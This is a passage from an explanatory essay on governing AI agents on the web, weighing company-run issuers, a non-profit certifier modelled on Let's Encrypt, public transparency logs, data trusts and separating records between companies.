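However, Cloudflare admits it doesn't yet fully know how to build such a system. With Privacy Pass, websites have no way to report how reliable an issuer's tokens were, so a new issuer can't easily earn a reputation. Open standards also don't guarantee a competitive market. Anyone can build a CDN on the web's open protocols, yet Cloudflare serves about 84% of the websites with a known CDN. Many website owners would probably accept whichever issuers and agents their CDN recommended.

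### A non-profit instead of a company

A non-profit could certify agents, much as Let's Encrypt certifies websites. The Internet Security Research Group, an American non-profit, launched Let's Encrypt in 2015 to provide free certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the genuine website. A website can get a certificate however few visitors it has. Its software proves that it controls the web address and usually receives the certificate within seconds.

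A similar service for agents could certify that a key belongs to a particular web address. This would remove the traffic requirement and the certifier's interest in selling other products, with almost no delay. But Let's Encrypt doesn't judge whether a website is honest, so fraudsters can get its certificates too. If the non-profit also investigated how agents behaved, it would need evidence from websites and a way to hear appeals. It would probably act more slowly than Cloudflare, which can see abuse on its own network and block it immediately.

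A non-profit can also become a single point of failure. In 2020 the non-profit Let's Encrypt found a bug in its checks that affected about 3 million website certificates, which industry rules required it to cancel within days. It cancelled about 1.7 million but left more than a million in place, because cancelling them would have disrupted websites that hadn't replaced them yet. A certifier of agents would face the same choice between enforcing its rules quickly, which could cut off innocent users, and leaving faulty certificates in place.

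### Public logs and transparency reports

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that makes it hard to issue a website certificate secretly. Google's engineers developed it after hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, in 2011 and created false Google certificates that were used to spy on people in Iran. Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to be in these logs since 2018.

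The log's software computes a hash of each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains:

```
hash A = hash(entry 1, entry 2)
hash B = hash(entry 3, entry 4)
final  = hash(hash A, hash B)
```

If someone changes an old entry, the final hash no longer matches the one that outsiders saved earlier. Each level halves the number of hashes, so proving that one entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes.

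Cloudflare, Visa and others could use such a log to record every agent they approve, refuse or remove, and why. Researchers could then check whether a company rejected its competitors' agents unusually often. The log needn't delay action against harmful agents, because a company could block an agent first and publish the decision within a day. But publishing a bad decision doesn't reverse it. The log should also cover only commercial operators, because listing self-hosted agents could permanently identify their users.

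Transparency reports do something similar for government requests. Google, Cloudflare and many other companies regularly publish how many they receive, and Google's figures showed how quickly geofence warrants were increasing. Companies compile the reports afterwards, so the reports don't delay investigations. They can show that governments are asking for more records, but not how the company itself uses those records. US law lets companies report national-security requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. For AI agents, the reports would be more useful if they included how many agents each company had cut off and how many of those decisions it later reversed.

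### Data trusts and separate records

In a data trust, an organisation with a duty to act for users decides who may use their data. Chan and colleagues suggest this as one possible protection for agent records, with either users' representatives or users themselves making the decisions. A trust could stop Amazon from using records of the woman's purchases to improve its shopping assistant, or challenge a police request that was too broad.

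How much the trust slows a company's response depends on what the trust controls. If the company keeps the records and needs permission only to share or reuse them, it can still block a dangerous agent immediately. If the company also needs permission to search them, an investigation has to wait for the trustees, who would need staff on duty at night. A trust that stored many companies' records itself would concentrate knowledge in a new place and be an attractive target for hackers.

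Data trusts are also largely untested for anything comparable. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed one in 2018 for data from a planned high-tech district in Toronto, but abandoned the project in 2020 before building it.

Separating records between companies reduces concentration more directly. A law could prevent a company from combining its CDN, payment and hosting records, even if it provided all three services. This would make it harder to connect the woman's medicine to her name, but also harder to connect the forger's orders to the forger. If investigators need records from three companies, and each independently has a 90% chance of answering within a day, the chance that all three do is only about 73%.

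Separation can also make services less reliable if an agent needs several companies to approve each action. Three systems that each work 99.9% of the time will all be working only about 99.7% of the time, which means roughly 26 hours of interruptions a year, compared with 9 for a single system.

Companies could avoid some of the delay by comparing records without pooling them. Private set intersection, which would let compute providers find shared customers, could also let two CDNs find accounts that both have flagged for forged prescriptions. But the CDNs would need a common identifier, such as an email address, and Cloudflare deliberately makes its Hashed User IDs different for each website. Without a common identifier, each CDN could still block the forger within seconds at the pharmacies it serves, but it could not find his other orders until the slowest company replied.
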